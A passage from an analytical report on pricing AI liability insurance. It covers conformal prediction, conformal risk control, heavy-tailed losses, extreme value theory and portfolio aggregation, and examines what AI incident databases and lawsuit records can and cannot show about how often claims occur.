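| Empirical Bernstein | $11,000 | 19,000 |
| Gaffke | $3,400 | 5,000 |

(The last two rows assume that 2% of policies have a claim and that each claim costs $200,000.)

There seems to be little room to improve on Gaffke's interval, which was always the shortest of the valid ones that Ming and colleagues tried in simulations. The usual normal approximation would give a margin of about $1,460, but it isn't reliable for data like these. When Abraham tested it on samples of 30 observations with three possible values, a nominal 95% interval contained the mean only 31% of the time for the worst distribution. The approximation fails when the sample lacks the rare values that make up much of the mean, which is the problem insurers face.

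This protection makes the margin grow with the limit. Suppose the insurer doubles the limit to $2 million and its records don't change, because no claim has come near the old limit. Hoeffding's margin doubles to $77,400, and Gaffke's rises from $3,400 to about $6,200. An insurer that insisted on a distribution-free price would have to charge buyers of higher limits for losses that nobody has recorded.

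All these margins depend on policy-years being independent, a stronger condition than exchangeability. If a single faulty model could cause claims on hundreds of policies, 1,000 policy-years would contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones.

### Whether conformal risk control helps

Conformal risk control looks closer to what an insurer needs, since it controls an average loss and not a miss rate. The user chooses a target for the average and a setting that reduces losses as it increases. For an insurer, the setting could be the deductible and the loss could be its payment on a policy. It would pick the smallest deductible for which

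(total payments on the n calibration policies + B) / (n + 1) ≤ target

where B is the most it could pay on one policy. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected payment on the next policy is then no more than the target. If the insurer could see the next policy's loss, it could choose the smallest deductible that brought the average payment over all n + 1 policies down to the target. Under exchangeability, the next policy is no different from the rest, so its expected payment would meet the target too. The insurer can't see that loss, so it assumes the worst, B, which can only make the deductible larger.

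With 1,000 calibration policies, 20 claims of $200,000 and a target of $4,500, total payments plus $1 million can be at most $4,504,500. This limits each of the 20 payments to $175,225, so the deductible is about $24,800. With a target of $5,000, the insurer would need no deductible.

Allowing for the unseen policy adds only about $1,000 here, compared with a margin of $3,400 for Gaffke's limit, because the guarantee is weaker. Like the coverage rate of a conformal interval, the expected payment is an average over all the calibration sets the insurer might have drawn. An insurer that calibrates on a lucky year will set the deductible too low, and the guarantee still holds as long as unlucky insurers set theirs high enough to compensate. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, contrast this with related methods that give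 high-probability statements about the true average.

Conformal risk control is almost no help in setting the premium itself. The average of past losses already equals the pure premium when averaged over data sets, and this needs no policy limit as long as the mean is finite. Insurers misprice because each has only one data set. Conformal risk control is better suited to adjusting contract terms, such as a deductible or the point at which reinsurance begins.

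Researchers have extended the method in several directions without removing the need for a maximum loss. The original, *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), assumes losses between zero and B. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) allows losses that don't fall steadily as the setting increases, but they must still lie between zero and one. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls the average loss in the worst cases, a measure insurers use for capital, but again assumes monotone and exchangeable losses. Bai and Ramdas make the method less conservative. In an image-classification test with a target of 15%, the standard version averaged a loss of 14.21% and theirs 14.95%, with prediction sets 17% smaller. For an insurer, the equivalent gain would be a slightly lower deductible.

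### What heavy tails do to the interval and the mean

Many heavy-tailed distributions have power-law tails. For large x, the chance that a loss exceeds x is roughly proportional to x^(−a), where a is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail. The variance is finite only if a is above 2, and the mean only if a is above 1.

None of this affects the rank argument, which doesn't use the size of the errors. Hong tested this in the earlier paper on conformal prediction for insurance, with 2,000 simulated data sets of 200 claims. In one experiment, part of each claim was the square of a variable with a tail index of 1.5. Squaring halves the index to 0.75, so these claims have an infinite mean. The 99.5% conformal bound still contained the next claim 99.65% of the time, while the bound from a gamma regression with the same target rate contained it only 70.2% of the time.

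The conformal guarantee came with wider intervals. On average, the conformal bounds were 1.74 times as high as the ideal one, compared with 1.08 times in an experiment with gamma-distributed claims. The 1.74 understates the expected ratio, which is infinite. With 200 claims, the bound is the largest claim after an adjustment for features, and the largest of 200 draws from an infinite-mean distribution also has an infinite mean. Another 2,000 simulations could therefore have produced a very different average.

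A simple case shows how quantiles and means can differ. Suppose every loss is at least $50,000 and the chance that a loss exceeds x dollars is (50,000/x)^a.

| Tail index a | 90% bound | 99.5% bound | Mean loss | Mean payment with a $1 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $158,000 | $707,000 | $100,000 | $97,500 |
| 1.5 | $232,000 | $1.7 million | $150,000 | $128,000 |
| 1.1 | $406,000 | $6.2 million | $550,000 | $179,000 |
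| 1 | $500,000 | $10 million | infinite | $200,000 |
| 0.75 | $1.1 million | $58.5 million | infinite | $273,000 |

As the tail index falls from 1.1 to 1, the 90% bound rises by less than a quarter while the mean goes from $550,000 to infinity. In the row for an index of 1, the average payment is almost exactly $200,000, which matches the running example. The policy in that example could therefore look ordinary even if the underlying losses had no finite mean. The pure premium would still be $4,000 because of the policy limit, without which no premium would be enough in the long run.

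A conformal bound also doesn't indicate how far a loss will exceed it. If losses follow a power law with tail index a, those above a bound average a/(a − 1) times that bound, which is twice the bound for an index of 2, three times for 1.5 and eleven times for 1.1. Two insurers could have the same 99.5% bound and exceed it equally often, yet one could lose several times as much as the other each time.

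### The reply from extreme value theory

Actuaries and hydrologists have long used extreme value theory to reason about events larger than any they have observed. The theory shows that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution with scale σ and shape ξ. For heavy tails, ξ is one divided by the tail index, so the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

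Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, combine this with the conformal method to get a finite bound from fewer calibration cases than the ordinary method needs. Instead of taking a ranked error from the calibration set, they fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the largest errors and read the bound off the fitted curve. If a share p of the errors exceeds a threshold t, the bound is

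q = t + (σ/ξ) × ((p/α)^ξ − 1)

Suppose an insurer has 200 calibration errors and wants a 99.9% bound, which would ordinarily need at least 999. Ten of the errors exceed its chosen threshold of $500,000, so p is 5%. With σ at $300,000 and ξ at 0.8, the bound is about $8.7 million. It would be $4.1 million if ξ were 0.5, and $15.2 million if ξ were 1. Ten errors are too few to distinguish these cases, since the standard error of ξ is then roughly 0.6. The differences don't matter for cover with a $1 million limit, because all three bounds exceed it, but they matter a great deal for higher limits.

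Pasche and colleagues account for part of this uncertainty by estimating the quantile cautiously. To get a 99.9% bound, the insurer can estimate the 99.95% quantile of the errors and use the upper end of a 99.95% confidence interval for it. The product of the two levels is just over 99.9%, so the guarantee holds if the confidence interval is valid. In simulations and a flood-forecasting application, this approach came closer to the target rate than ordinary conformal prediction did at such extreme levels.

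That condition brings back the kind of assumption that conformal prediction was meant to avoid. The confidence interval is valid only approximately, for large samples, and only if the generalized Pareto curve describes the tail beyond the data. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) also describes the method's coverage as asymptotic and dependent on assumptions. Assuming a shape for the tail is weaker than assuming a full distribution for all losses, and it may be reasonable for river levels, where rain causes both ordinary floods and the largest ones. It is harder to justify for AI claims. The curve could fit twenty disputes over chatbot refunds well and still be no guide to the cost of a class action over a hiring tool, because a different legal process produces that loss.

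Extreme value theory provides an estimate of the mean, which an interval can't. The average excess above the threshold is σ/(1 − ξ) if ξ is below 1. In the example, that is $600,000 when ξ is 0.5 and $1.5 million when it is 0.8. The insurer can use these figures to price a layer of cover where it has few or no claims, as long as it accepts that the price comes mostly from the fitted curve.

### Why single-policy intervals don't add up to a portfolio

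An insurer's solvency depends on its total claims, and adding up the bounds for its policies can give a bound on the total that is far too low or far too high. The 90% intervals that contain only zero add up to zero, although the expected total is $4 million. If a fifth of the claims cost $600,000, as before, the 99.5% bound for each policy is $100,000, and the 1,000 bounds add up to $100 million. If the policies are independent, the true 99.5% bound on the total is a little under $8 million.

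The 99.5% guarantee for each policy's bound does not extend to the sum of the bounds. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent cases and a large calibration set, the chance that m intervals with coverage 1 − α all contain their values approaches (1 − α)^m. For 1,000 policies at 99.5%, that is about 0.7%. To be 95% sure that all 1,000 bounds hold, the insurer would have to set each one at about 99.995%, which requires around 19,500 calibration policies.

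Hong does not distinguish between a single claim and an insurer's total losses in an example with 22,036 personal injury claims. The 99.5% bound for a single claim is $544,093, and Hong suggests that an insurer could meet the Solvency II rules by holding that much capital for the whole line of business. Solvency II applies its 99.5% standard to the insurer's total losses over a year. The claims average $38,367 and come from accidents over nine and a half years, so they cost nearly $90 million a year, while $544,093 would cover about 14 average claims.

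The total also depends on how losses on different policies are correlated, which single-policy intervals don't show. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 2% chance of a $200,000 claim in any year. If the policies are independent, the insurer pays around 20 claims a year, give or take four or five. If the claims instead come from a shared fault that affects all 1,000 policies at once, one year in fifty, each policy still has a 2% chance of a claim, and the interval from zero to zero still contains 98% of annual losses in the long run. But the insurer now pays nothing in most years and $200 million in the year the fault occurs. The pure premium is $4,000 per policy in both cases, but with the shared fault, the insurer needs enough capital to pay 1,000 claims at once.

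Very heavy tails weaken pooling even when policies are independent. If losses had no limit and a tail index of 0.75, a portfolio ten times as large would typically have total losses about 21 times as large, so the loss per policy would more than double. Policy limits prevent this by giving every payment a finite variance.

The insurer can get a valid interval for the total by treating each year's total as a single case. This accounts for any dependence between policies within a year, because the totals already include shared losses. However, the years must be exchangeable, including in portfolio size, and each year supplies only one calibration case instead of hundreds. A finite 99.5% bound requires at least 199 cases, so the insurer would need at least 199 years of data.

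## Tests of conformal intervals on real insurance data

An insurer can't use intervals for single policies to set its capital, but it could use them to show how uncertain a particular quote is. Researchers have tested them on motor, crop and injury claims, and the coverage rate was close to the target wherever they measured it. This is mostly because of how they split the data. In the largest test, the coverage rate could be this close to the target even if the intervals missed nine out of ten policies with a claim.

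### Three tests of the two-stage method

Graziadei and colleagues tried their two-stage method, which forecasts the number of claims and then the average cost per claim, on three data sets:

- 10,000 simulated policies with ten features each. Each policy has an even chance of being claim-free by design, and otherwise draws a Poisson count averaging about 1.05.
- 163,212 Belgian motor liability policies from 1997, with features such as the driver's age and the car's horsepower.
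- 9,507 units of Brazilian soybean insurance. A unit is one municipality in one of six growing seasons between 2016 and 2022, with data on its soil and weather.

They shuffled each data set, used half of it for training, a quarter for calibration and a quarter for testing, and aimed for 90% coverage. They forecast the number of claims with a random forest of 1,000 trees. For claim size, they compared a gamma regression with a second random forest. They also tried an "out-of-bag" version of the conformal method, without a calibration set, and a conventional bootstrap, which simulates new claims from the fitted gamma regression.

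| Data | Gamma regression | Random forest | Out-of-bag forest | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 90.25% (23,718) | 90.29% (12,161) | 91.11% (8,660) | 30.83% (50,790) |
| Belgian motor | 89.70% (2,902) | 89.93% (1,334) | 91.34% (398) | 11.05% (7,656) |
| Brazilian crop | 90.71% (459,557) | 90.50% (349,026) | 90.67% (158,655) | 29.62% (616,466) |

(Average interval widths are in brackets, in euros for the Belgian data and reais for the Brazilian data.)

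All six results for the split method are within one percentage point of the target. Chance alone would move the Belgian rates by about 0.2 points either way and the others by about 0.9, so these gaps are no larger than the theory predicts.

The choice of model affected the width of the intervals. On the Belgian data, the random forest's intervals were less than half as wide as the gamma regression's, with almost the same coverage rate. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Nonlinear Dynamics in Catastrophe Bond Pricing*, found a similar but smaller gain for catastrophe bonds, which pay investors extra interest for taking on disaster risk. Boosted trees predicted that extra interest, which is a market price rather than a claim amount, with intervals 8% narrower than a linear regression's, at comparable coverage rates.

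### The out-of-bag version

The out-of-bag version tests each past policy on the trees that weren't trained on it, so it can train on all the data, which the split method divides in two. Its intervals were 29% narrower than the split forest's on the simulated data, 55% narrower on the crop data and 70% narrower on the Belgian data.

A change in how the severity forest is trained probably narrows the intervals more than the larger training set, which Graziadei and colleagues credit, at least for the Belgian data. The forest learns only from policies with claims in the split version, but from every policy in the out-of-bag version, and most of those have an average cost of zero. Its forecasts are therefore much lower, which reduces the errors on policies without claims. Adding 40,803 policies to a training set of 81,606 seems unlikely to cut the width by 70% on its own.

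The exact coverage guarantee no longer holds, because a past policy's error is calculated from only some of the trees, while a new policy's forecast uses all of them. An average over fewer trees is noisier, so the past errors tend to be slightly too large and the intervals slightly too wide. The Belgian result fits this explanation, with coverage of 91.34%. That is 1.3 points above the target, far more than chance would produce with 40,803 test policies. The error is on the safe side here, but Graziadei and colleagues don't prove that it always will be.

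### What a 90% rate hides when most policies have no claim

About 88.8% of the Belgian policies had no claim. If the random forest's intervals contained zero for all of these policies, they would account for 88.8 points of its 89.93% coverage rate, and the remaining 1.13 points would come from the 11.2% of policies that had a claim. The intervals would then contain the actual cost for only about 10% of the policies with claims. The same calculation gives 8% for the gamma regression and 23% for the out-of-bag forest.

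These are the lowest rates that fit the published figures. If some intervals start above zero, they miss some claim-free policies, so the rate among policies with claims must be higher to make up for it, and could in principle be 100%. Neither Graziadei and colleagues nor the other insurance studies below report that rate.

The interval widths suggest that the true figure is low. Two of the first three policyholders in the Belgian data had claims, averaging 1,426 and 1,618 euros per claim. If intervals of average width started at zero, the random-forest interval would end at 1,334 euros and the out-of-bag interval at 398 euros, so neither would contain either value. This is only a hint, because widths differ between policies.

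The bootstrap may have worked well on policies with claims, although Graziadei and colleagues conclude that it performed poorly. Its intervals were the widest of all and had a coverage rate of only 11.05%, which is almost exactly the share of Belgian policies with claims. A gamma distribution never produces a loss of zero, so intervals drawn from it would exclude zero and miss every claim-free policy. If that is what happened, the bootstrap intervals contained about 99% of the costs on policies with claims, while the conformal intervals may have contained 10%. The bootstrap would then have been more useful to an insurer that wanted to know how much a claim might cost.

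The problem is smaller when claims are common. Graziadei and colleagues report that 32.57% of the units in the crop data have claims. That figure could be a copying error, since the simulation's design implies almost the same share, 32.5%, but the bootstrap results allow a rough check. The bootstrap intervals covered 29.62% of all crop units. If they missed every unit without a claim, they covered 91% of the units with claims, close to the 90% target. A share of about a third is therefore plausible. Given that share, the random forest's overall coverage of 90.50% requires at least 71% coverage among the units with claims.

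### Calibrating the policies with claims separately

The insurer can fix this by calibrating separately on policies with claims. If policies are exchangeable, the cost of a future policy that has a claim will then fall inside its interval at least 90% of the time. Since the insurer doesn't know in advance whether there will be a claim, it adds zero to the set of possible outcomes. A forecast might read "either nothing, or between 300 and 6,000 euros".

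This set doesn't indicate how likely a claim is, so the insurer still needs its frequency model. The insurer also needs enough policies with claims for calibration. A quarter of the Belgian portfolio contains about 4,570, which is ample. The running example's 500 calibration policies include about ten, which is just enough for a finite 90% interval but too few for a 95% one.

*Classification-Powered Conformal Inference for Zero-inflated Outcomes* argues that separate guarantees for zeros and non-zeros are often unnecessary. It also objects that the resulting prediction set can have a gap between zero and the smallest plausible positive value. The gap is awkward in the paper's application, forecasts of carbon monoxide above a safety threshold, because a level that could be either zero or high could also be anything in between. For insurance, a gap seems harmless, because a policy can easily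 have either no claim or one of several hundred euros, with little chance of a claim for five euros.

The paper's alternative first uses a classifier to pick out a share r of policies that look safe, and predicts exactly zero for them. If a share β of those really are zero, the intervals for the remaining policies need a coverage rate of only

(0.9 − rβ) / (1 − r)

to reach 90% overall. With r at 80% and β at 95%, that is 70%, so the intervals can be shorter.

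For liability cover, this makes the problem worse. Suppose the classifier marks 90% of the running example's policies as safe, and 98.5% of those turn out to have no claim. The intervals for the other policies then need a coverage rate of just 13.5% for the overall rate to reach 90%. Two thirds of all policies with claims are in the "safe" group, where the method is certain to miss them.

### Hong's upper bounds

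Zeros don't arise in Hong's two papers, because the real data in both consist only of positive claims. Hong's 2025 method needs no model and no split. For each of n past claims, it adjusts the cost Y for the difference in features between the new claim and the old one:

W = Y + (sum of the new claim's features − sum of the past claim's features) / n

It then ranks the adjusted costs and takes one near the top as the upper bound for the new claim.

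Hong applies the method to 22,036 personal injury claims, with features such as injury codes and the month of the accident. Because the method divides by n, features with these ranges can move the bound by only about two cents. The bounds of $85,333 at 90%, $148,993 at 95% and $544,093 at 99.5% are therefore percentiles of past claims, the same for a bruise as for a fatal injury. Hong suggests using the 99.5% bound as Solvency II capital.

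Hong infers from simulations that these bounds meet their target coverage rate, but didn't test them on held-out claims. Each simulation used 2,000 data sets of 200 claims and a 99.5% target.

| Simulated claims | Hong's bound | Gamma regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 99.50% (1.08) | 99.75% (1.11) | 98.10% (0.31) |
| Heavy tail, finite mean | 99.60% (1.13) | 57.80% (0.07) | 98.80% (0.31) |
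| Heavy tail, infinite mean | 99.65% (1.74) | 70.20% (0.28) | 98.80% (0.55) |

(The figures in brackets compare the average upper bound with the best bound that is the same for every claim.)

The gamma regression works when claims follow a gamma distribution and fails badly otherwise, which is Hong's main argument for avoiding models. The random forest deserves more attention than it gets, because although its coverage falls about a percentage point short of the target, its bounds are only a third to a half as high as Hong's. In the first two simulations, a single feature almost entirely determines the cost of a claim, so a model that uses it can forecast very accurately, but Hong's bound does not use it. Split conformal prediction could correct the forest's coverage, but at the 99.5% level it would need 199 calibration claims on top of the training set, and each data set had only 200 claims.

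Hong's 2026 method makes more use of the features. The actuary chooses a formula h that turns features into a rough forecast, subtracts that forecast from each past cost, ranks the differences, and adds the difference at a chosen rank to the forecast for the new claim. Apart from an adjustment for negative results, this is split conformal prediction with a formula fixed in advance instead of a trained model, so every past claim can be used for calibration.

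In simulations with 50 past claims and a 90% target, all nine formulas Hong tried had coverage rates of 90% to 92%. Their average bounds ranged from 0.62 to 1.87 times the best fixed bound. The lowest bounds came from formulas that closely resembled the one used to generate the claims, which a real insurer wouldn't know.

Hong used 1,339 real car injury claims to bound the cost of one more. The 90% bound was $8,330 with a formula based on the claimant's features and $8,090 without it, so the formula didn't help. There was little reason to expect it to predict costs, since it was the logarithm of one plus the claimant's age and numerical codes for gender, marital status, insurance and seat-belt use. One prediction isn't enough to estimate a coverage rate, but Hong could have estimated one by leaving out each of the 1,340 claims in turn and predicting its cost from the rest.

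Hong also argues that actuaries have almost no other usable method with a finite-sample guarantee, because computing an exact conformal interval would require checking infinitely many possible losses. This criticism is fair for many versions of full conformal prediction, but not for the split version, which gives the interval by an explicit formula.

### Tweedie regression and boosted trees

Manna and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of error measures, using 10,296 car insurance records and a 95% coverage target. They fitted a Tweedie regression and LightGBM, a fast form of boosted trees, to 4,000 records, calibrated on another 4,000 and tested on the remaining 2,296. They repeated this with 100 random splits.

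Average coverage was between 94.87% and 95.02% for every model and error measure, but interval widths differed greatly. With LightGBM, dividing each error by its expected size under the Tweedie model made the intervals 33% narrower than raw errors did. Adding a second model to predict the error size narrowed them by only another 2.5%. The deviance residual, a standard alternative, made the intervals 24% wider than raw errors did.

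Adjusting the two ends of the interval separately also made it wider, by about 55% for LightGBM with the Tweedie scaling. This is probably because the method reserves half of its permitted misses for losses below the interval. Few losses can fall there when the lower end is at or near zero, so the upper end has to rise to cover more of the large losses.

The model in this test predicts each driver's total claims over the past five years, whereas an insurer setting a premium needs to predict claims for the coming year. The strongest predictor was whether the driver had lost their licence in the past seven years, which in some cases could have resulted from an accident included in those claims. An insurer setting next year's premium wouldn't have information about the consequences of future accidents, so its intervals would probably be wider.

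### Why a random split is an easy test

Graziadei et al. and Manna et al. shuffled their records before splitting them, which makes the calibration and test records exchangeable even if the original records weren't. If claims had doubled in cost every year, each set would still contain the same mixture of cheap and expensive years, and coverage would still be about 90%.

In tests by Manna and colleagues, coverage varied between splits about as much as theory predicts. With 4,000 calibration records and 2,296 test records, the predicted standard deviation is about 0.57 percentage points. Across their 100 splits, the main methods had standard deviations of 0.54 to 0.62 points. A large discrepancy would have pointed to a programming error. Such tests provide useful information about interval widths, but they can't show whether next year's policies will behave like last year's.

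In the crop data, a drought can affect many municipalities in the same season, and a random split spreads them across the training, calibration and test sets. The model can then learn about a drought from some municipalities and be tested on their neighbours. But an insurer pricing next season's policies has no records from that season.

### Training on earlier years and predicting later ones

A more realistic test would fit the model to the earliest years, calibrate it on later ones and measure the coverage rate on the most recent. None of these claims studies did this, so none reports a coverage rate for a later year. The Belgian data come from a single year, but the other datasets included dates. The crop data record the season, Hong's injury data record the months of accident and settlement, and Manna and colleagues' data included each policy's start date, which they dropped.

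Inflation alone could reduce coverage. Burning Cost (2026), a blog for insurance pricing teams, reports that British motor claims inflation was roughly 10% a year in 2022 and 2023. If claim sizes follow an exponential distribution and grow at that rate, a 90% upper bound based on one year's claims would contain 87.7% of claims a year later and 85.1% after two years. The share of claims above a 99.5% bound would rise from 0.5% to 1.25% in two years. An insurer can first restate old claims at next year's prices, but the coverage guarantee then depends on its inflation forecast.

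Claim counts in one month often resemble those in the month before. This dependence also breaks exchangeability, but it is less of a threat. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) proves a limit on how much coverage split conformal prediction can lose to it when the insurer trains on the earlier data and calibrates on the later. The loss is small if the dependence fades quickly compared with the length of the record. If the dependence were negligible after three months and the insurer had 120 months of data, the main terms of the limit would be of the order of 3/120, or 2.5 percentage points. An earlier result used the square root of that ratio, about 16 points. The theorem does not cover a steady trend like inflation, because its effect doesn't fade.

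Practitioners already recommend splitting by date. Burning Cost's *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Insurance Pricing Models*, a training course, calls this the most important practical decision in its module and orders policies by accident year. But its worked example uses simulated motor policies, and an accompanying exercise adds artificial accident years to the data. If those years are unrelated to the losses, splitting by them is equivalent to splitting at random.

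Graziadei and colleagues mention non-exchangeable data only as a direction for future work, but they have published their code and the Brazilian crop data, which would allow a real test. An insurer could train on the first four seasons, calibrate on the fifth and predict the sixth. The sixth season would include more than a thousand municipalities but only one season's weather, so a single drought could determine the result.

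## What incident databases and court records say about how often AI causes claims

Motor insurers can test a pricing method on thousands of past policies. For AI cover, the closest public substitutes for those records are databases of AI incidents and lawsuits, which show what kinds of harm occur and who sues over them. They can't be used to calculate how often policies lead to claims, because they list events rather than policies, and only events that someone made public.

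### How events get into the databases

According to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, only three databases try to capture public information about AI harms in general. One of them, the AI Incident Database, started as a spreadsheet in 2018, its founder recalled at a government workshop in May 2026 (McGregor 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). According to the database's own history, early contributors searched Google for keywords and read the promising links on the first three pages of results. Anyone can now submit a news article, court filing or other document, and human editors review it.

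*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the system. A chatbot's wrong answer doesn't qualify if nobody relied on it, and neither does an invented citation that a lawyer catches before filing. A voice-cloning scam qualifies even if a bank employee stops the transfer, so some incidents cause no loss that anyone could claim for. Editors record risks that haven't yet harmed anyone separately as "issues", a category that *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) traces to a backlog of such reports in the review queue.

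To avoid double counting, editors attach every document about the same event to one entry, so a later lawsuit over that event normally goes into the existing entry. In October 2025 the database had about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Editors use the date of the event where they can, and otherwise the date of a lawsuit or news report.

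The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor to give policymakers evidence about AI incidents. It automatically finds news articles and groups those about the same event. Its monthly totals include hazards, meaning potential dangers, as well as actual incidents. George Washington University's Database of AI Litigation lists lawsuits from the first complaint onwards, whether or not a court publishes an opinion. A dismissed suit counts as much as one that ends in a large payment, which is reasonable for insurers because many liability policies also pay to defend suits that fail.

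### Why incidents and lawsuits disagree

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND examined incident databases and court records for *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026. Hinton reports that 599 of the 713 generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes, and that 150 of the 249 generative AI lawsuits in the litigation database (60%) accused developers of violating intellectual property rights or training their models improperly.

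The incident database's editorial rules explain part of this discrepancy. Collecting data to train an AI system doesn't by itself count as an incident, so a complaint that a developer copied books for training doesn't qualify. Most of the litigation therefore concerns conduct that the database wasn't designed to record.

The other part is probably that copyright owners know which developer to sue, and the developer can usually pay, whereas the victim of a deepfake scam often can't identify the scammer and would struggle to collect any money.

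Neither group of cases has much to do with a business that buys cover for its chatbot. Liability policies normally exclude harm the policyholder intends, which rules out the scammers, and the copyright suits are about how developers build models. That leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits, although some of the misinformation incidents may involve a business's own chatbot. Ninety-nine is the minimum number of calibration cases for a 99% interval, but these suits don't come from one insurer's policies, and the database doesn't show which defendants had insurance.

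Counts of AI lawsuits vary widely by source. In a report with MIT and a company called Testudo, Gallagher Re cites more than 700 American generative AI lawsuits between 2020 and 2025, nearly three times RAND's total, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). The two counts presumably use different definitions of an AI lawsuit. An insurer that switched from RAND's count to Gallagher Re's would nearly triple its estimate of how often companies face a suit.

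### How little the record covers ordinary deployers

The AI Incident Database has a field for deployers, but the field covers anyone who put the system to use, including scammers and other attackers. The number of deployers listed therefore doesn't show how many potential policyholders there are.

The database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, which *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorted by theme. Scams and impersonation made up 27, political influence operations 25 and synthetic sexual images 12. Only five concerned employment, pricing or profiling, the theme that includes hiring tools.

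Businesses do appear when their mistakes happen in public. Another 19 entries covered errors in legal filings and other formal documents, and 18 covered robotaxis, delivery robots and other physical systems. Courts publish their orders sanctioning lawyers, and passers-by can film a crash. If a shop's chatbot misquotes the refund policy and the shop quietly pays the customer, journalists usually have nothing to find. Atherton and McGregor warn that harms inside private organisations, or in ordinary administration, may be underrepresented for this reason. They add that a lack of records doesn't show an industry has had no incidents.

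### Testing the record against a frequency model

The public record falls short on every part of a claim frequency: the group of policies, their exposure and their number of claims.

The first problem is that the incident database doesn't cover a defined group of deployers. It includes any harm in the world that its editors learn of, whereas the running example has 1,000 known deployers. TIME reports that incident reports most often name the major AI developers, and calls this unsurprising given their market dominance. A company with far more users than its competitors can be named most often even if its product is the safest.

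The database also leaves out everyone who had no incident, but a frequency model needs claim-free policies as much as those with claims. If an insurer built its calibration set from database entries, every company in the set would have had at least one incident, unlike a typical new policyholder. Surveys are better in this respect because they include firms without problems. The Geneva Association's survey of business insurance buyers found that many firms had already experienced problems with generative AI, but the problems firms report in a survey may not lead to claims.

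Exposure data is missing for almost every kind of AI. Self-driving cars are the main exception, because companies that test them in California have to report collisions and the state publishes the miles driven. Abraham and colleagues used this data to check what could be learned from the incident database alone. They found 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in 57% of the months. Their statistical models corrected for mileage and reporting delays, but they still judged the models inadequate without a panel of experts to interpret the results. For deepfakes they had no equivalent of mileage, so they estimated exposure from the number of stars on eight GitHub software projects, which is too weak a basis for an insurer to write a policy.

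Entries also differ in how much harm they represent. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Each 2024 entry described one person's suicide. Of the 2025 entries, six described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three were composite accounts, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. They estimated that the 12 entries together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Harm therefore rose threefold, sixfold or at least 5,000-fold from 2024 to 2025, depending on whether one counts individual cases, entries or conversations.

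Counting incidents by the date they happened causes fewer problems than counting them by the date editors added them. Editors added 148 entries from May to July 2026, and 119 of the first 122 give an incident date. Only 41 of those 119 incidents happened in those three months, while 47 happened before 2026, the earliest in January 2020. At least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton noticed local reports of fake election videos and looked for earlier cases. Atherton says such clusters shouldn't be used to measure how often harm occurs.

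Insurance analysts cite incident totals as a trend. The broker WTW reported that AI incidents rose by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026). The AI Incident Database added 101 entries from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 from May to July 2026, an increase of 47%. Riskier AI, wider use, more press attention or editors processing more reports could each cause such a rise. Separating the effect of wider use from that of riskier AI requires data that most AI companies don't publish.

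The records don't link incidents to insurance claims. Entries describe allegations and rarely mention whether the company had a policy or what its insurer paid, so we can't tell from them what share of incidents led to claims. If one incident in ten did, the pure premium would be ten times as high as if one in a hundred did.

### What selection does to the calibration step

If an insurer calibrates its prediction intervals on cases from news reports, the conformal guarantee applies to the next claim that makes the news, which may be quite different from the next claim the insurer receives.

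Take the earlier version of the running example, in which four claims in five cost $100,000 and the fifth costs $600,000. Suppose that the press reports half of the large claims and one in fifty of the small ones. Suppose also that companies settle 90% of the large claims and half of the small ones before anyone files a lawsuit, because they have more reason to keep the large ones quiet. An insurer with many years of complete cost data for each record would then see the following:

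| Record | Claims a year | Average claim | Pure premium | 90% upper bound on a claim | Share of all claims within the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 20 | $200,000 | $4,000 | $600,000 | 100% |
| Press reports | 2.3 | $531,000 | $1,230 | $600,000 | 100% |
| Lawsuits | 8.4 | $124,000 | $1,040 | $100,000 | 80% |

Press reports make claims look rarer and more expensive than they are. They miss so many claims that these two errors don't cancel out, and the estimated pure premium is less than a third of its true value. When the data come from lawsuits, the prediction interval is wrong as well. A nominal 90% bound contains only 80% of claims because most of the large ones never reached a court.

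A longer record wouldn't help, because each additional year has the same bias. An insurer could correct for the bias by giving more weight to the kinds of claims that seldom become public, but it would need to know what share of each kind does. It could learn that only by comparing the public record with a complete set of claims, which would make the public record unnecessary.

The example also optimistically assumes that the insurer can see what each claim cost. Settlement amounts are often confidential, even after a lawsuit has begun, so a litigation database may show that a case ended but not how much was paid.

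### Claims that arrive years later

Late claims are a problem even for an insurer with perfect records of its own policies, because at the end of the year it can't tell a policy whose claim hasn't arrived yet from one that will never have a claim.

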